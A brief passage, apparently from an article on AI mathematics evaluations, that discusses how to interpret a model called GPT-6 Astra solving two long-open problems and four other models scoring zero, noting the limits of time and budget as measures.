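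The two problems that GPT-6 Astra solved in the original run had been open for decades, so its answers clearly added to what people knew. But those decades don't measure how hard mathematicians had worked on the problems, and 16 hours of an AI system's time may include an enormous number of steps. The other four models' zero scores are harder to interpret, because a model that needed another hundred dollars gets the same score as one that would never have found a proof.
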